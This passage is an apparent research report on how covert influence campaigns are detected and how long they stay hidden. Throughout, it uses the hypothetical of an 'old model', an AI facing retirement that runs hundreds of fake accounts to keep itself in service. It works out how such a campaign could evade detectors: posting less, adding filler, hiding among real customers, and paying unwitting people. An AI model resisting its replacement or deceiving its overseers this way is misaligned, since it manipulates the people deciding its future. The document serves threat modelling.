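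Antonakaki and Ioannidis also built a simulated Telegram in which an AI model wrote 100 of the channels, and every detector failed there. The AI-written channels reacted to the same news in much the same way, so even ordinary channels looked coordinated. Their median similarity score was about 40 times that of the real channels. If many genuine users let AI write their posts, real platforms could become more like this simulation.

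The simulation also suggested that a successful campaign can hide among the people it persuades. In each of two runs, 15 channels outside the campaign repeated its claim in their own posts. The similar-meaning detector wrongly flagged about 65 ordinary channels per run, including 11 that had picked up the claim this way. In the old model's case, customers the campaign had persuaded would look like part of it.

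### Why posting less often helps so much

The formula behind the similarity score shows why frequency matters. Suppose two channels have published n₁ and n₂ posts of their own, and c pairs of those posts match. The strength of the link between the channels is

w = c / √(n₁n₂)

and a channel's score is the sum of its five strongest links. The division is the correction for volume. When Antonakaki and Ioannidis left it out, large news channels ranked above the campaign, simply because they covered the same events.

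For example, a campaign channel might make ten ordinary posts a day for two weeks, plus campaign posts that each have one match in each of five partner channels. At four campaign posts a day, every channel publishes 196 posts, of which 56 match. Each link has a strength of 56/196, or about 0.29, and the five links add up to a score of 1.43. At one campaign post a day, 14 of 154 posts match, and the score is 0.45.

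Genuine channels also score above zero. In one week of real data with no campaign, their median score was 0.14 and their 90th percentile was 0.44. The louder campaign scores more than three times that 90th percentile, but the quieter one barely reaches it, so roughly one genuine channel in ten would look at least as suspicious as the quieter campaign.

Adding ordinary posts has the same effect as making fewer campaign posts. In the simulated Telegram, campaign channels averaged 45.5 ordinary posts a day. At that rate, the score at four campaign posts a day would fall from 1.43 to about 0.40. An AI can write such filler for almost nothing. This works better for a news channel than for an account posing as a customer, which would attract attention by posting 50 times a day.

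An investigator can counter this simply by collecting only posts about the model's retirement. This removes the filler and sharply raises the campaign's share of the remaining posts. It also sharply raises the share from real customers who want to keep the model, and their posts have much in common too.

### Whether months of observation would help

The score is a rate, so it does not grow as the campaign goes on. Doubling the period doubles both the matches and the total posts. After 26 weeks, the quiet channel in the illustration would have 182 matching posts out of 2,002, and its score would still be 0.45.

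Longer observation reduces noise. A genuine channel that happened to score 0.45 in one busy fortnight would probably fall back towards its usual level, while the campaign channel's score would stay the same. But some genuine channels are that similar every week because they relay the same news agencies, so more data would only confirm the similarity.

Antonakaki and Ioannidis tested two weeks of activity by newly created channels, and note that longer periods might give different results. They also tested quiet campaigns with only ten channels, whereas the old model has 300 accounts. A score based on the five strongest links ignores how many other accounts match. A method that looked for unusually large clusters would have more evidence, if the accounts kept making the same few points.

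Months of data are valuable once someone has found part of a campaign, because the known accounts show what to look for. When Pacheco and colleagues looked beyond a single day, they found that the 404 accounts using Backfire Trump belonged to a network of 1,175. *Uncovering Coordinated Cross-Platform Information Operations Threatening the Integrity of the 2024 U.S. Presidential Election Online Discussion* (2024) describes a group of coordinated accounts that its researchers detected on X in May 2024. Searching June and July for accounts that shared nearly the same links brought the total to 40. By July 1, however, more than 500 accounts had shared the suspicious websites, so sharing them was weak evidence that an account belonged to the group.

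*Detection and Characterization of Coordinated Online Behavior* (2024), a survey of the field, describes methods that build a separate network for each period and add the networks together, giving recent periods more weight. This makes sense for a campaign that keeps changing its tactics, but it discounts the older evidence an investigator would need against a campaign whose accounts match only once every few weeks, and then only faintly.

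None of these studies followed a quiet, AI-written campaign for months, which is the case that matters most for the old model. The results so far suggest that time helps an investigator who has a lead or can see evidence that accumulates, such as repeated logins from one machine, but may do little for someone with only public posts and a similarity score.

### False alarms when campaigns are rare

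When campaign accounts are rare, even a good detector can flag far more genuine accounts than campaign ones. Suppose that 50 of the 100,000 accounts discussing a topic belong to a campaign, and that a detector catches 80 percent of them while wrongly flagging 1 percent of the others. It would flag 40 campaign accounts and about 1,000 genuine ones, so only about 4 percent of the flagged accounts would belong to the campaign.

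Those proportions are realistic. Twitter told a US Senate committee that it had identified 50,258 automated, Russian-linked accounts that posted about the 2016 election, or 0.016 percent of all its accounts. *Unsupervised detection of coordinated information operations in the wild* (Smith, Ehrett and Warren, 2024) examined four topics on Twitter in which known campaigns had taken part. Campaign accounts made up between 0.05 and 0.30 percent of the accounts in each. In a sample of tweets about Donald Trump and Joe Biden from October 2020, 59 of about 110,000 accounts belonged to campaigns.

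Many published tests assume a much larger share of campaign accounts. Ariyarathne and colleagues used equal numbers of campaign and genuine accounts, and their detector found about 88 percent of the campaign accounts. If it also wrongly flagged about 12 percent of genuine accounts, as the balanced test suggests, it would flag some 12,000 genuine users in the example above while catching 44 campaign accounts. The method could still be useful for checking accounts already under suspicion.

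A second, independent test makes the results much more reliable. If investigators put the 1,040 flagged accounts through another test that is equally accurate but uses different evidence, about 32 campaign accounts and 10 genuine ones remain, so about three in four of the remaining accounts belong to the campaign. Smith and colleagues' method applies this principle by looking for hashtags that attract suspiciously many accounts with weak warning signs, such as an empty profile or an unusual posting program.

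They measured the results by average precision, which is the share of flagged accounts that belong to a campaign, averaged over strict and loose thresholds. For tweets about Xinjiang, a region of China, the warning signs alone scored 0.41 and the hashtags alone 0.17, but together they scored 0.90. The combined score was 0.63 for Hong Kong, 0.31 for Trump and Biden, and 0.13 for Black Lives Matter. Even the lowest figure was 76 times better than picking accounts at random. The true scores may be somewhat higher, because flagged accounts from any campaign that Twitter had missed counted as false alarms.

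The improvement depends on the tests making mistakes for different reasons. Members of a fan club may use the same phrases, share the same links and post on the same evenings, so several tests could wrongly flag them at once. Device and payment records help partly because fans of the same product do not normally share a phone.

### Who gets wrongly flagged

Mistakes are also unlikely to fall evenly across political groups. Antonakaki and Ioannidis set each detector's threshold low enough to catch 80 percent of a campaign's channels, then counted the genuine channels it flagged. The similar-meaning detector flagged at most 0.3 percent of genuine channels when campaigns posted four times a day, but 16.6 percent for the hardest campaign, which posted once a day in each channel's own voice. In the test, where about 5 percent of channels belonged to the campaign, that would be about 32 genuine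 channels flagged for every 8 campaign channels. Campaign channels make up a far smaller share of a real platform.

The detector wrongly flagged 30 percent of the channels offering alternative views of geopolitics, 29 percent of those that collect open-source intelligence, 27 percent of those aligned with Iran, 16 percent of pro-Russian channels, 2 percent of Palestinian and other Arab channels, and no Israeli ones. When the similar-wording detector searched for a campaign during the June war, it flagged 62.5 percent of Israeli channels and 8 percent of Palestinian and other Arab ones. The Israeli percentages are rough because there were only eight such channels, but both detectors made more mistakes with groups whose members tend to repeat one another or relay the same sources.

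A platform that lowered its threshold to catch quiet campaigns would therefore risk silencing some political communities far more than others, so it has a reason to keep the threshold high or to act only when private data confirm its suspicion. The old model's campaign would benefit from the same caution, because the genuine accounts most like the campaign's belong to the company's most devoted customers, and a platform would not want to be caught banning them for agreeing with each other.

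## Reading the record of how long covert operations lasted and who exposed them

Researchers can test a detector on invented campaigns, but they need real operations to learn how long campaigns stay hidden and how they come to light. They can measure how long an operation stayed hidden by counting from the earliest activity investigators later found to the date someone first revealed publicly that the activity was covert. The true start may be earlier. The record can include only operations that somebody eventually found.

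### Operations that stayed hidden for years

In 1950, anti-communist intellectuals founded the Congress for Cultural Freedom in West Berlin. It held conferences and published magazines such as *Encounter* openly, but the US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) secretly paid for much of this work through private foundations. In 1964 a congressman examining tax-exempt foundations named one that had passed on CIA money. In April 1966, about 16 years after the Congress was founded, the New York Times reported that it had received CIA support. The Congress later changed its name and continued with money from the Ford Foundation.

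An Indian operation lasted almost as long. EU DisinfoLab's *Indian Chronicles* (2020) traces it to the Srivastava Group, a company in New Delhi, and dates its start to 2005. The group ran more than 750 fake news outlets covering 119 countries. It also used more than ten organisations accredited to the UN Human Rights Council, most of them defunct until it revived their names, and the identity of Louis Sohn, a prominent human rights scholar who had died in 2006.

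EU DisinfoLab, a non-profit group that studies disinformation, found the operation by accident. According to the Indian news site The Wire, its researchers were investigating possible Russian disinformation when they noticed that a website called EP Today was republishing articles from Russia Today. That site led them to the rest of the network. The operators had used Russian and American articles to make Indian messages look neutral or foreign, but the Russian articles drew the investigators' attention. EU DisinfoLab published its findings about EP Today in October 2019 and about 265 fake local outlets a month later. By December 2020 it had found almost three times as many outlets, and the operation was still running. SabrangIndia reported that a new site, EU Chronicle, had replaced EP Today.

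Secondary Infektion, a Russian operation, used fake accounts and forged documents to sow conflict between Western countries. *Exposing Secondary Infektion* (Nimmo, François and colleagues, 2020) documents at least 2,500 pieces of content in seven languages on more than 300 platforms, dating from 2014 into 2020. The operators usually abandoned an account after a single post, so accounts built up neither a history that could give them away nor an audience. *Secondary Infektion Press*, a collection of news coverage, includes a Le Monde headline describing the campaign as "vast but ineffective".

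The first lead was a set of 16 fake accounts that Facebook removed in May 2019. Euromaidan Press' *Secondary Infektion* (2020) recounts how researchers followed these to scores of other accounts on more than 30 platforms, and how Graphika then spent about six months tracing the operation. The operators continued after the first reports, and in late 2019 they leaked documents about trade talks between Britain and the United States.

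Western operations can also stay hidden for years. Stanford Internet Observatory's *Unheard Voice* (2022), written with Graphika, examines accounts that Twitter and Meta removed that July and August. The accounts had promoted American interests in the Middle East and Central Asia through a series of campaigns over almost five years. The investigators concluded that the activity probably originated in the United States, and Meta later linked it to people associated with the US military.

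The operators were not especially good at hiding. They used computer-generated faces, fake news outlets, petitions and hashtags, all of which investigators knew from earlier operations. Most posts got no more than a handful of likes or reposts, and only 19 percent of the accounts had more than 1,000 followers. The platforms did not say what first made them suspicious, so evidence may have slowly built up until someone noticed.

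In September 2019, Graphika named another long-running operation Spamouflage, from "spam" and "camouflage", because its accounts hid posts supporting the Chinese government among unrelated filler. Graphika has traced the activity back to at least 2017, so it was hidden for about two years. The operation continued after it was exposed. The Decoder reported that in May 2024 OpenAI found it using OpenAI's models to praise China and attack the country's critics.

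### Operations found within a year

Doppelganger, another Russian operation, ran more than 60 websites, including copies of news sites such as Spiegel, Bild and the Guardian. The sites carried articles that criticised Ukraine and Western sanctions, and fake accounts and advertisements promoted the articles on social media. Nimmo and Agranovich (2022), in *Removing Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior From China and Russia*, date the operation's start to May 2022. Meta investigated after journalists in Germany reported on part of the operation, and announced in September that it had removed the network, which had stayed hidden for about four months.

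Before that investigation began, Meta's automated systems had already removed most of the operation's accounts, pages and advertisements, apparently without anyone at the company realising that they were part of one operation. Nimmo and Agranovich call it an "attempted smash-and-grab", so its operators may never have planned to stay hidden for long.

But Doppelganger's operators did plan to continue. As Meta blocked their websites, they set up new ones. The operation continued even after Meta named two Russian companies behind it in December 2022. Stanford FSI's *How Coordinated Inauthentic Behavior continues on Social Platforms* (2024) found seven Doppelganger websites with active accounts on X. Every day, Meta's staff were still blocking the operation's attempts to get new accounts.

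Careless copying helped Meta link another group of accounts across platforms. Its investigators noticed Facebook posts that contained "RT", the X shorthand for a repost, or the names of X accounts, apparently because the operators had copied the text from X without editing it. On November 30, 2023, Meta named 90 connected accounts on X, 85 of which came from China. At least 65 of the Chinese accounts were created between April and September of that year, so they had existed for two to eight months.

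By mid-February 2024, X had removed only four of the 90 accounts, and the Washington Post reported that the rest were still there. About 12 days later, X suspended 81 more. Researchers at Stanford then found another 21 accounts that seemed to belong to the Chinese network, and ten of those were still active in May. In this case, detection took a few months and the response took another three, even though Meta had published the account names.

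Meta also caught a small Chinese network that had targeted four audiences at different times between autumn 2021 and September 2022, with about six accounts for each. The accounts posted during working hours in China, when those audiences would usually have been asleep. Few people engaged with them, and some of those who did called them fake.

### AI-written comments on Reddit

The University of Zurich experiment on Reddit's r/changemyview forum lasted four months, about as long as Doppelganger lasted before its exposure. It was a good test of whether people notice AI-written persuasion, because members go there to argue and award a "delta" to comments that change their minds. According to the researchers' draft, the AI-written comments earned deltas at three to six times the human rate. The university told 404 Media that the results would not be published.

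According to The Express Tribune's *University researchers run bot experiment on Reddit users without consent*, the accounts posted more than 1,700 comments on a forum with about 3.8 million members. The AI posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed Black Lives Matter, among other identities. Users apparently did not suspect an AI, even though these were bold claims to make to so many sceptical people.

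Reddit's software did better than its users at detecting the accounts. The moderators' announcement, preserved in AI Incident Database's *Unauthorized Experiment on CMV Involving AI-generated Comments* (2025), lists only 13 accounts that were still active. Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users* adds that automated spam filters had "shadowbanned" the other 21, hiding their posts from other users without telling the account holders.

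The filters must have acted before Reddit knew about the experiment, because the draft the researchers sent the moderators when they confessed already mentioned the removals. Presumably the filters treated the accounts as ordinary spam.

The experiment became public because the researchers had promised their university's ethics board that they would disclose it. They wrote to the moderators in March 2025. The moderators filed a complaint, waited for the university to respond, and told the forum's members the following month.

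Human review made detection harder in the experiment than it would be in an AI-run campaign. A researcher read every comment before it was posted to check that it was not harmful, and could have stopped any that contained an obvious blunder. Some operators of the campaigns that OpenAI reported in May 2024 were less careful and accidentally posted messages that came from OpenAI's own system.

### What AI companies can see

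Reddit could see the Zurich accounts but not the instructions that produced their comments. When a campaign uses a commercial AI model, the model's provider can see the instructions and any planning the operators do in the same conversations.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a commercial service that used more than 100 Facebook and X accounts to spread political messages for clients in several countries. The operator used Anthropic's model, Claude, to give each account a consistent personality and politics, and to write replies in the right language. Claude also decided whether each account should like, share, comment on or ignore a post. A person set up the service and chose its aims, but it was closer to an AI-run campaign than an operation that uses a chatbot to translate slogans.

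The accounts engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts. None of the operation's posts went viral, and Anthropic believes that the operator preferred to promote moderate views steadily over a long period. This would have made the accounts harder to notice on social media, but Anthropic still detected them. It used software that groups and summarises large numbers of conversations, which helps its staff notice patterns of misuse that no single conversation reveals. It also used classifiers, which check requests and answers for signs of harm.

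Anthropic banned the operator. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) links the service to an actor that OpenAI had already disrupted in 2024 under the name "A2Z". If the link is right, the operator had moved from OpenAI's model to Anthropic's.

Other operators have done the same. OpenAI's *Operation "Stop News"* (2025) describes the return of a Russian operation that OpenAI had exposed a year earlier. This time the operators also used other companies' AI tools to make videos for YouTube. Companies can counter such moves by sharing what they find. The investigation behind OpenAI's *Disrupting a covert Iranian influence operation* (2024) benefited from information Microsoft had published the week before. That operation also came back, and OpenAI reported on it again in 2025.

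In the Burke Institute case, a small amount of AI use exposed a much larger operation. According to Security Affairs' *OpenAI banned Russian ChatGPT accounts backing covert influence operation*, the social media posts the operators wrote with ChatGPT led OpenAI to the rest of the operation.

The operation was also probably hidden for less time than the age of its website suggests. Fortune (2026) checked archived copies of the site and found that it had published nothing until October 2025, about ten months before the operation was exposed. Afterwards the institute denied the accusations and kept posting, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The influence operation that ran on borrowed reputations*.

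### Dark Clark and Bogus Bylines

On October 8, 2026, OpenAI published *Disrupting AI-enabled "false front" operations*, its findings on two operations it calls "Dark Clark" and "Bogus Bylines". Both hid behind apparently independent people and organisations.

Dark Clark was a Russian operation in Latin America that mostly tried to damage Ukraine's reputation there, but also interfered in local politics, especially in Argentina and Bolivia. The operators sometimes used ChatGPT for propaganda, such as fake leaked documents and scripts for audio recordings. But they mainly used it to write reports for an unknown superior, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Bans Russian and Iranian ChatGPT Accounts Behind "False Front" Influence Operations* (2026).

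No social media platform could have seen those reports. They discussed wages and hiring and firing decisions at a supposed research institute, the Social Research Center (Johnson, *OpenAI says Iran, Russia used AI journalists, think tanks*, 2026). OpenAI concluded from these details that the operators probably controlled the institute rather than merely working for it or observing it. Darren Linvill, a researcher at Clemson University, told NPR that the operators had wanted a shortcut and that "it helped get them caught" (*OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns*, 2026).

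The institute claimed to study the Indian diaspora in Latin America and India's relations with the region. Using the invented name Mia Clark, the operators hired local researchers, paid their salaries and directed their work. Lautman (2026) writes in *OpenAI Disrupts Another Russian Influence Operation With Possible Links to Prigozhin's Network* that the institute published more than 60 articles, many containing original research. The staff apparently did not know they were working for Russians.

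This is a strong disguise because the writers were real people who believed in their work. A search for fake accounts or copied text would have found nothing wrong with them, and they could not leak a secret they did not know. But somebody had to pay and supervise them, and the operators gave themselves away by reporting on that work.

The operation's greatest success was in Peru. By their own account, the operators posed as education officials in Lima in May 2026 and told schools to hold events about Ukraine featuring Stepan Bandera, a Ukrainian nationalist whose movement killed Poles and Jews during the Second World War. Some schools reportedly complied and sent back photographs. A Peruvian news outlet covered one event, a Polish outlet picked up the story, and a far-right Polish member of the European Parliament responded by suggesting an entry ban for Bandera's supporters.

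OpenAI could not rely on the reports alone, because some exaggerated the operators' successes or claimed credit for other people's work. OpenAI confirmed that the articles in the Peruvian case existed. In other cases, the operators took credit for actions that investigators had previously linked to Politology, a Russian influence network, including an invented story that Argentina's president had bought expensive Cartier collars for his dogs. The operators also repeatedly asked ChatGPT about Politology, but OpenAI could not establish that Politology was behind Dark Clark.

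Other evidence had already exposed part of Politology's operation. In February 2026, Forbidden Stories, a group of investigative journalists, used leaked internal documents to report that Russia's foreign intelligence service had taken the network over. In July, other investigators found invoices showing that it was paying for ChatGPT and Claude.

Bogus Bylines was an Iranian operation that invented seven journalists. It used ChatGPT to polish long articles, most of them about the war between the United States and Iran, and to write pitches to editors. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, reports that almost 100 articles appeared in about a dozen outlets, the earliest in July 2025 and the latest in October 2026. OpenAI thought the operators might be a company working for hire but could not identify them.

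The operators also produced batches of social media comments, which got few likes, views or replies. One of the outlets that carried their articles had nearly two million Facebook followers, though not all of them would have read the articles, and Johnson notes that the articles often drew little reaction. Still, NPR reports that across the campaigns OpenAI examined, those that placed stories in established outlets seemed to have reached more people than those that relied on fake accounts.

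### How far the campaigns spread

OpenAI rates influence operations on the six-category Breakout Scale, which measures how far a campaign spreads beyond its own accounts. The table simplifies the categories and includes examples that OpenAI has rated.

| Category | How far the campaign spread | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One platform, with little sign that real people shared it | The Iranian operation from 2024, after its return in 2025 |
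| 2 | Several platforms, with no sign that real people shared it widely | The same Iranian operation in 2024 |
| 3 | Several platforms, with some spread among real people | Burke Institute (low end of the category) |
| 4 | Established news outlets | Bogus Bylines |
| 5 | Politicians, celebrities or other public figures | Dark Clark |
| 6 | A change of policy, other concrete action or a call for violence | None so far |

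Most operations that OpenAI tracks fall into the first two categories. PC Gamer's *OpenAI says it busted a shadowy Chinese operation that used ChatGPT* (2026) reports that one Chinese operation used ChatGPT to stir up anger about American data centres and received the lowest rating. Dark Clark was the first Category 5 operation that OpenAI had disrupted. Before that, Graphika had found that AI-assisted operations reached few real people.

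The scale does not measure persuasion. A campaign reaches a high category when a politician responds to it, even if it changes nobody's mind. A campaign that quietly persuades a few important people could get a low rating, so if the old model aimed to convince five managers, it could succeed and still be in Category 1.

Wide reach also attracts fact-checkers. In March 2026 the fact-checking organisation Lupa Media reported on a false TikTok video from Dark Clark claiming that Ecuador's government was recruiting citizens to fight for Ukraine. In May the Bolivian government denied a claim, made in a fake recording, about cutting off water to La Paz. Both responses exposed a falsehood quickly, but OpenAI did not publicly connect the two falsehoods to one operation until several months later.

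### What led to exposure

The table puts the main cases together. "Time hidden" runs from the earliest known activity to the first public exposure.

| Operation | Began | Exposed | Time hidden | Who found it | What gave it away | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Congress for Cultural Freedom | 1950 | 1966 | About 16 years | US journalists | Funding through foundations | Continued under a new name |
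| Indian Chronicles | 2005 | 2019 | About 14 years | EU DisinfoLab | Republished Russian articles | Continued with a replacement site |
| Secondary Infektion | 2014 | 2019 | About 5 years | Facebook, then outside researchers | 16 fake accounts | Continued into 2020 |
| Unheard Voice | About 2017 | 2022 | Almost 5 years | Twitter and Meta | Not disclosed | Unknown |
| Spamouflage | By 2017 | 2019 | About 2 years | Graphika | Political posts among spam | Still active in 2024 |
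| Doppelganger | May 2022 | By September 2022 | About 4 months | German journalists | Imitation news sites | Still active in 2024 |
| Chinese accounts on X | Mostly April to September 2023 | November 2023 | 2 to 8 months | Meta | Text copied between platforms | Most stayed up for three more months |
| Zurich experiment | November 2024 | April 2025 | About 5 months | The researchers themselves | Confession | Already over |
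| Burke Institute | October 2025 | August 2026 | About 10 months | OpenAI | AI-written social media posts | Website continued |
| Bogus Bylines | July 2025 | October 2026 | About 15 months | OpenAI | Use of ChatGPT | Some posts stayed up |
| Dark Clark | By March 2026 | October 2026 | At least 7 months | OpenAI | Internal reports written with ChatGPT | Unknown |

Where the cause is known, exposure usually began with a particular lead, such as a reused article, a careless copy or a confession. No investigator describes accumulating weak evidence from many posts until it passed a threshold. These cases therefore give little support to the idea that length alone exposes a campaign. Unheard Voice could be an exception, because the platforms did not explain what led them to act.

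The longest cases also rule out a high exposure rate for at least some operations. If operations had a constant 2 percent chance of exposure each week, about 0.5 percent would stay hidden for five years and fewer than one in a million would last 14 years. At 0.1 percent a week, nearly half would last 14 years.

Part of the explanation is that few people were looking. Platforms only began to search seriously for foreign influence operations, and to announce what they had removed, after the 2016 US election, when the Indian operation was already more than a decade old. The operations in the table that began after 2020 were all exposed within about 15 months, which could mean that investigators have improved. But no operation that recent could have stayed hidden for ten years yet, and any that are still secret are missing from the comparison.

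A campaign's length mattered in two indirect ways. Every extra month gave the operators another chance to make a mistake, such as pasting in the wrong text or describing their work to a chatbot. Length also meant that a discovery exposed much more. Sixteen accounts led to six years of Secondary Infektion's posts, and one website led to a network of more than 750 outlets. Six months of posting would not necessarily expose the old model, but one mistake in the sixth month could expose the whole campaign.

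### Whether staying hidden limited the audience

Secondary Infektion's secrecy limited its audience, because an account that posts only once cannot attract followers. The low engagement reported in Unheard Voice is weaker evidence of a trade-off between secrecy and reach. The operators it describes used familiar methods and took no extraordinary care to stay hidden, so their posts may have failed because people found them uninteresting.

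The Congress for Cultural Freedom and the Indian network partly escaped this trade-off. *Encounter* was widely read, and the Indian network's organisations had a place at the United Nations. Both operated openly and hid only who was behind them, so a larger audience did not automatically reveal the secret. Dark Clark's institute worked the same way, while the operators' false stories reached large audiences through real schools and news outlets.

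The old model could therefore pay real people to start a users' association instead of running 300 fake customers. These people might sincerely want to keep the model and never learn who was paying them. Their posts would be genuine, so a coordination detector that flagged their accounts as fake would be mistaken, even though there was a covert campaign. The evidence would be in bank transfers, emails, contracts and the memories of employees who had never met their employer.

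## Allowing for operations that were never found

A list of exposed operations can't by itself give the exposure rate, because it leaves out operations that are still secret and those that ended before anybody noticed them. Both gaps can make investigators look more successful than they are.

### Operations that are still secret

Suppose 100 operations all began five years ago, with the same constant exposure rate and an average of ten years before exposure. By now investigators will have found 1 − e^(−5/10) of them, or 39 percent. Those 39 operations stayed hidden for only 2.3 years on average, because none can have stayed hidden for more than five. Someone who knew only about those 39 might take 2.3 years as typical and conclude that investigators had already found almost 90 percent of all operations.

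If the true average is μ years and the operations began T years ago, the average among those found so far is μ − T/(e^(T/μ) − 1). The table shows how little we can infer about μ from this average when T is five years.

| True average time to exposure | Share found after five years | Average time hidden, among those found |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 92% | 1.6 years |
| 10 years | 39% | 2.3 years |
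| 100 years | 5% | 2.5 years |

The true average in the bottom row is fifty times that in the top row, but the averages in the record differ by only about 11 months. When exposure is rare, the few discoveries are spread almost evenly over the five years, so they average about two and a half years however low the rate is.

The standard correction for this problem in medical research is to count the time that surviving patients have lived so far as well as the time until each death. Here, the 39 exposed operations were hidden for about 90 years in total and the other 61 for 305 years. That gives 39 exposures in 395 years, or about one every ten years, which is the correct rate. Medical researchers can use this correction because they know how many patients are still alive, but nobody knows how many operations are still hidden.

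The short times before exposure among recent operations are therefore weak evidence that investigators have improved. Apart from the Zurich experiment, only Doppelganger and the Chinese accounts on X began early enough to have stayed hidden for even 18 months.

### Operations that ended unseen

Economists who study cartels, in which companies secretly agree to keep prices high, have a similar problem. Several studies used the lifespans of convicted cartels to estimate that a cartel has about a 15 percent chance of being caught each year. Harrington and Wei (2017), in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us …?*, show that this figure is the chance that a cartel ends in a given year for any reason, including a quarrel between its members.

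By one estimate, a cartel has a 17 percent chance of ending each year. If discovery accounts for 16 of those 17 percentage points, the authorities eventually catch about 94 percent of cartels, compared with about 6 percent if it accounts for only one point. The convicted cartels would have the same average lifespan in both cases, so lifespans alone can't show how many cartels escape detection.

When cartels differ from one another, the average duration of detected cartels can be lower than the average for all cartels, because those that are easy to catch are overrepresented and tend to be short-lived. It can also be higher, because fragile cartels often collapse before anyone finds them.

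Influence operations also end for ordinary reasons, such as an election passing or a client no longer paying. The old model's campaign would end once the company had decided about the replacement. At the exposure rate in the ten-year example, the campaign would have only a 5 percent chance of being exposed during its six months. Someone might still find the stored records later, but fewer people would have a reason to look.

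### Estimating the hidden number from overlap

Biologists can estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking them and putting them back, then catching a second batch and counting how many have marks. This method, called capture-recapture, also works with lists. *On the Reliability of Multiple Systems Estimation for the Quantification of Modern Slavery* (2021) explains how researchers can compare lists of possible victims from, say, the police and a charity. A larger overlap suggests that fewer victims are missing from both lists.

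Suppose one investigator has found 40 influence operations, another has found 30, and 12 are on both lists. The second investigator found 12 of the first one's 40, or 30 percent. If that investigator finds 30 percent of all operations, then 30 finds imply a total of 100:

N = (40 × 30) / 12 = 100

The two lists together contain 40 + 30 − 12 = 58 different operations, so by this estimate 42 remain unseen. A formula in *Citation Analysis with Mark-and-Recapture* (2015), which applies the method to academic references, gives a standard deviation of about 16, so chance alone could easily produce an estimate of 80 or 120 total operations.

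The method also assumes that the investigators work independently. If they share tips, the estimate will be too low. Suppose the second investigator found 6 of the 12 shared operations only because of tips from the first. Without those 6, the second list has 24 operations, 6 of them shared, and the estimate rises from 100 to 40 × 24 / 6 = 160.

If the investigators watch different platforms, the estimate will instead be too high. Imagine 80 operations, of which 40 use only Facebook, 30 use only YouTube and 10 use both. One investigator finds 40 of the 50 on Facebook, and another finds 30 of the 40 on YouTube. Only about 6 operations will be on both lists, so the estimate is 200 when the true number is 80.

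*From Blackbirds to Black Holes* (2017), which applies the method to astronomy, gives two further conditions: the population must not change between the counts, and each member must be equally likely to be caught. Influence operations start and stop all the time, and some are much better hidden than others. If another 100 operations were invisible to both investigators, their lists would be the same and the estimate would still be 100.

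### Whether anyone has tried it

No published study seems to apply capture-recapture to influence operations. The closest parallel is again with cartels. In *A tip of the iceberg?*, Ormosi (2011) used European cases from 1985 to 2005 to estimate that the authorities discovered less than a fifth of cartels. Ormosi looked at how often the authorities caught the same companies again, rather than comparing two lists. The true rate may be even lower, because companies that have never been caught are probably harder to catch.

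Influence operators also return after exposure, so researchers could try the same approach with them. But investigators watch known operators especially closely. *Hoodwinked* (Colliver, King and Maharasingam-Shah, 2020) reviewed the 78 networks that Facebook removed for coordinated inauthentic behaviour between July 2018 and July 2020. In 25 cases, Facebook credited an ongoing investigation or a link to accounts it had already removed. A high rate of catching old operators again would be weak evidence about the chance of catching a new one, such as the old model.

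Comparing the platforms' lists would also be difficult. Outside tips contributed to 29 of the 78 removals. Google's *Influence Operations Bulletin Q1 2026* (2026) has about 90 entries, four of which credit leads from Meta. Some entries cover the same operation in different months, and none gives a start date.

The platforms also define operations differently. In *The Accidental Origins, Underappreciated Limits, and Enduring Promises of Platform Transparency Reporting*, François and douek (2021) found that Google and Twitter had listed removals from the Chinese operation Spamouflage, while Facebook's reports on coordinated inauthentic behaviour had not. Twitter's archive covered only operations it could link to a state. If an operation is missing from a company's list, the company may therefore have found it but put it in another category. Shared leads would make an estimate too low, mismatched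 definitions would make it too high, and nobody knows which error is larger.

### Finding what they look for

Facebook's reports named Russia and Iran as the source of a network more often than any other country. Colliver and colleagues warn that this may only show where Facebook and outside researchers were looking. Governments can also influence where Facebook looks. François and douek describe how the French government sent Facebook evidence of Russian operations in Africa while people associated with the French military were running their own operation there.

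Platforms also have reasons to label operations selectively. A company has much less to explain when it removes a network as spam than when it announces an influence operation. But a company that wants to look vigilant can use the more serious label more often. François and douek point out that a rise in announced removals is hard to interpret without knowing how many operations exist.

Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) concludes that looking for suspicious behaviour still works against operations that use AI. Its evidence is that Meta found the networks it removed through their behaviour, technical clues and connections between accounts. A network that gave itself away in none of these ways would not be in the sample. Still, Meta did catch some careful networks, including one from Iran that used proxy servers and clean devices to hide its connections. It also found about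 575,000 mostly dormant accounts, mass-produced in Pakistan, which someone was probably ageing for later use.

Tests of coordination detectors can have the same bias. Smith and colleagues scored their method against operations Twitter had already found and assumed there were no others. If Twitter and the detector both miss quiet campaigns, those misses don't lower the detector's score.

### What outsiders can still see

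Independent researchers could once check some of the platforms' work. *Suddenly, Foreign Influence Research Is Good Again* (DiResta, 2026) reports that the Stanford Internet Observatory published more than 70 analyses of removed networks and influence operations between 2019 and 2024. Platforms often gave researchers the data from these networks, who could then follow an operation onto other sites and judge whether anyone had paid attention. The observatory has since closed, which DiResta, who worked there, attributes to political pressure. By early 2024, X had largely stopped exchanging information about such networks with other companies.

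In August 2026, X announced that it had found about 200,000 suspected Chinese accounts, 200 of which posted about American AI and energy policy (Nitzberg 2026, *X reveals foreign adversary behind fake accounts disseminating anti-data center messaging*). It was X's first public announcement of this kind in years. DiResta notes that X did not say what the other 199,800 accounts had done or how much engagement the 200 had received. OpenAI had described what looks like the same network almost three months earlier.

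The US government has also cut back. In February 2025 the Justice Department dissolved an FBI team of about 30 people who tracked foreign influence and passed intelligence to Facebook and Twitter, according to CNN (2026). The State Department closed its office for countering foreign influence that April, and the Pentagon had already cancelled a programme that funded related research, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Countering foreign influence on elections and democracy requires more—not less—research* recounts. In August the Director of National Intelligence announced the closure of the Foreign Malign Influence Center, which Just Security's *What Just Happened?* calls the last federal body dedicated to tracking such operations.

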